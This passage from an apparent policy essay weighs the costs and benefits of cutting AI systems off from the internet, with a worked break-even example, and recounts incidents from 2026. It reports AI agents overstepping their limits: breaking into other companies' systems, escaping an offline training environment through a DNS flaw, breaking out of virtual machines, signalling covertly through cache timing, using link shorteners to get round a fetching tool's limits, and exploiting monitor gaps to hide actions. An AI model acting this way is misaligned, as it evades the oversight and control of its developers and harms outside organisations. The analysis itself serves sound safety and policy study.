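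Nobody has measured how much less useful a general assistant would be without a model of humans, because nobody seems to have built one. The filtering experiments left general ability almost intact, but the subjects they removed were far rarer than information about people. The loss would probably be so large that the restriction makes sense only for specialised systems.

### When a restriction pays

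A restriction pays when the harm it can be expected to prevent is worth more than the usefulness it removes:

(p₀ − p₁) × H > V

Here p₀ is the probability of harm without the restriction, p₁ is the probability with it, H is the size of the harm and V is the value lost. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A company with 100 engineers is deciding whether to disconnect its coding assistant from the internet. Each engineer would lose 40 hours a year, at $75 an hour, so V is $300,000. The harm it fears is an attack on outsiders or a leak of customers' data, which would cost $50 million. Disconnecting the assistant would remove 60% of the risk, and the rest would remain because the assistant could still act through its operators. The restriction breaks even when:

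p₀ × 0.6 × $50,000,000 = $300,000, so p₀ = 1%

If the only alternative is open access, the company should disconnect the assistant when it puts the chance of such an attack or leak above 1% a year. But the company could also give the assistant a frozen corpus. Suppose this halves the risk and costs only $60,000 a year in lost work.

| Chance of harm in a year with open access | Net gain from disconnecting | Net gain from a frozen corpus | Best choice |
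|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$270,000 | −$35,000 | Open access |
| 0.5% | −$150,000 | +$65,000 | Frozen corpus |
| 1% | $0 | +$190,000 | Frozen corpus |
| 3% | +$600,000 | +$690,000 | Frozen corpus |
| 10% | +$2,700,000 | +$2,440,000 | Disconnect |

If the chance of harm is 3%, disconnecting the assistant is much better than leaving it online, but limiting it to the frozen corpus is better still. The company has to compare each restriction with the next cheapest one. Going from the frozen corpus to no access costs another $240,000 and removes only another 10% of the risk, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds 4.8%.

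The probabilities should also account for any harm the restriction causes. If out-of-date security advice raised the chance of an equally costly leak by 0.2 percentage points, it would cost the company an average of $100,000 a year. At a 0.5% chance of harm, the company would then lose $35,000 a year with the frozen corpus instead of gaining $65,000. Refreshing the copy every night might be a cheap way to keep the advice current.

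The rule is hardest to use in the cases where people most want to use it. AISI's hacking exercises measured how often Mythos 5 overstepped, but not how often real harm would follow, and a company's assistant does quite different work. The company might reasonably estimate the probability of harm at anywhere from 0.1% to 3%, and the best choice in the table is different at the two ends of that range. The problem is worse for a catastrophe. If H were $10 billion, disconnecting the assistant would be worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 20,000 a year, but no test could distinguish that from 1 in 200,000. The decision then depends on how far the company trusts its arguments about the system's goals. The rule still helps people see which number they disagree about.

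### Restricting by task or by stage

A company can reduce the cost of a restriction by applying it only where it costs little. Suppose that four fifths of the $300,000 cost of disconnecting the assistant comes from a tenth of its tasks, such as checking for newly reported flaws. Disconnecting it only for the other tasks would cost $60,000. If the risk is spread evenly over all tasks, the company keeps nine tenths of the protection, and the break-even probability falls from 1% to about 0.22%.

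The risk may be uneven, because the tasks that need the web may also be the ones in which the assistant encounters planted instructions. Someone also has to decide which tasks qualify for web access. A fixed list keeps the assistant from pressing operators for exceptions but is somewhat less flexible.

The case for restricting access by stage is that access is most dangerous and least useful while a model is still in development. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that such a model may not yet have completed its safety training. No customer depends on it for current news yet.

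OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes such a scheme, in which a model passes from research to use by employees and then by the public, with a safety review before each step. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure of the model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product. This is close to Chalmers's suggestion that researchers lower the barriers gradually if they like what they see.

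The weakness of a staged scheme is that good behaviour offline is only indirect evidence of good behaviour online. A model may recognise that its surroundings are artificial, as GPT-6 Astra did in most of its runs in the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues. A model that learns to browse in a simulation, where its actions affect no one, might also act as though this were true on the real internet, much as Mythos 5 treated real developers as part of an exercise. Nobody appears to have tested whether offline training has this effect.

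### Why developers gave the restrictions up

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell advised that if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, they should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers instead of a general-purpose agent. Nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive, so no developer had to conclude that it was time to follow this advice.

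In April 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, summarised earlier thinking in an essay for *Time* as a list of things not to do with powerful AI:

- Don't teach it to write code, because this could help it to improve itself.
- Don't connect it to the internet, and let it learn only what it needs to help people, leaving out how to manipulate them.
- Don't give it a public interface that lets anyone build it into their own programs.
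- Don't start an arms race, because this rewards speed over safety.

The second rule on the list covers most of the proposal to keep a system ignorant of people. Tegmark wrote that the industry had already broken all the rules. A month earlier, OpenAI had begun offering some ChatGPT users a browser.

The break-even rule helps explain why. In 2023 the leading models used a browser so badly that they could do little harm with it, while customers wanted up-to-date answers immediately. Each extension of access probably seemed worthwhile at the time. By 2026 the models could attack other companies' systems, but developers had built products around browsing, so the value lost by removing access had grown along with the danger.

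Competition also discouraged restrictions. A developer that restricts its own system bears the whole loss of usefulness, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders who might otherwise have been harmed. If the company in the example had to pay only a tenth of the $50 million, the frozen corpus would break even for the company at a probability of 2.4% instead of 0.24%. Between those two probabilities, the restriction is worthwhile for society as a whole but loses money for the company that adopts it. A rival without the restriction can also offer customers a more useful product.

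Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physical isolation would require developers to station research teams at the data centres (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) adds that he doubted that the gain in safety would justify this burden for a company acting alone.

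A duty that applied to every developer would remove most of this disadvantage to careful developers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continue, and a regulator could impose this requirement on careful and careless developers alike.

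### OpenAI's pause

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research machines until it had checked each kind of work. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and that a significant number of jobs were still waiting for safer environments in August. The new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

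OpenAI had by then been moving its training to what it calls an offline world, a frozen corpus in which models can practise browsing and using applications. This arrangement failed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

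The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this three weeks later. The offline training policy must have predated the pause, because the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) says that the model escaped from the offline world. Some reports nevertheless presented the policy as new. OpenAI used the pause to repair the barrier and kept training offline afterwards.

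During the repairs, OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for ways out. It had kept some connections open for services such as logging and identity checks, and the agents gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every one of them. They also broke out of virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to isolate a program, and passed messages to each other by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI was reassured that the agents found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors.

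That reassurance depends on the monitors working. According to The Straits Times, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research said in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

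Eleven days is only about 3% of a year, and OpenAI has not said what they cost, but they would still have been expensive for a company with thousands of researchers and a lot of computing power to keep busy. Much of that cost came from the failure of a restriction that OpenAI had already paid for. But OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, so it knew that such activity was likely enough to matter.

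Training offline seems to have smaller continuing drawbacks. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. This is the company's own judgement, but it has a strong interest in training good models and would have little reason to accept a restriction that badly damaged them. OpenAI also avoided the expense that Adler described by using network controls to cut the connections rather than moving its researchers into the data centres.

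Anthropic placed a similar restriction on its internal evaluations on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal effects. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, which will make its models harder to compare with others on those tests.

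Anthropic also built tools that detect and block such actions. These tools stopped all of the reported cases, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this is weak evidence of how the tools would handle new ones. If they work, they could make it safe to restore some access. Anthropic has said it will keep the wider restriction until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

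In November OpenAI was still training its most advanced models without live internet access. It plans to continue this until better safeguards justify more access, and has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.
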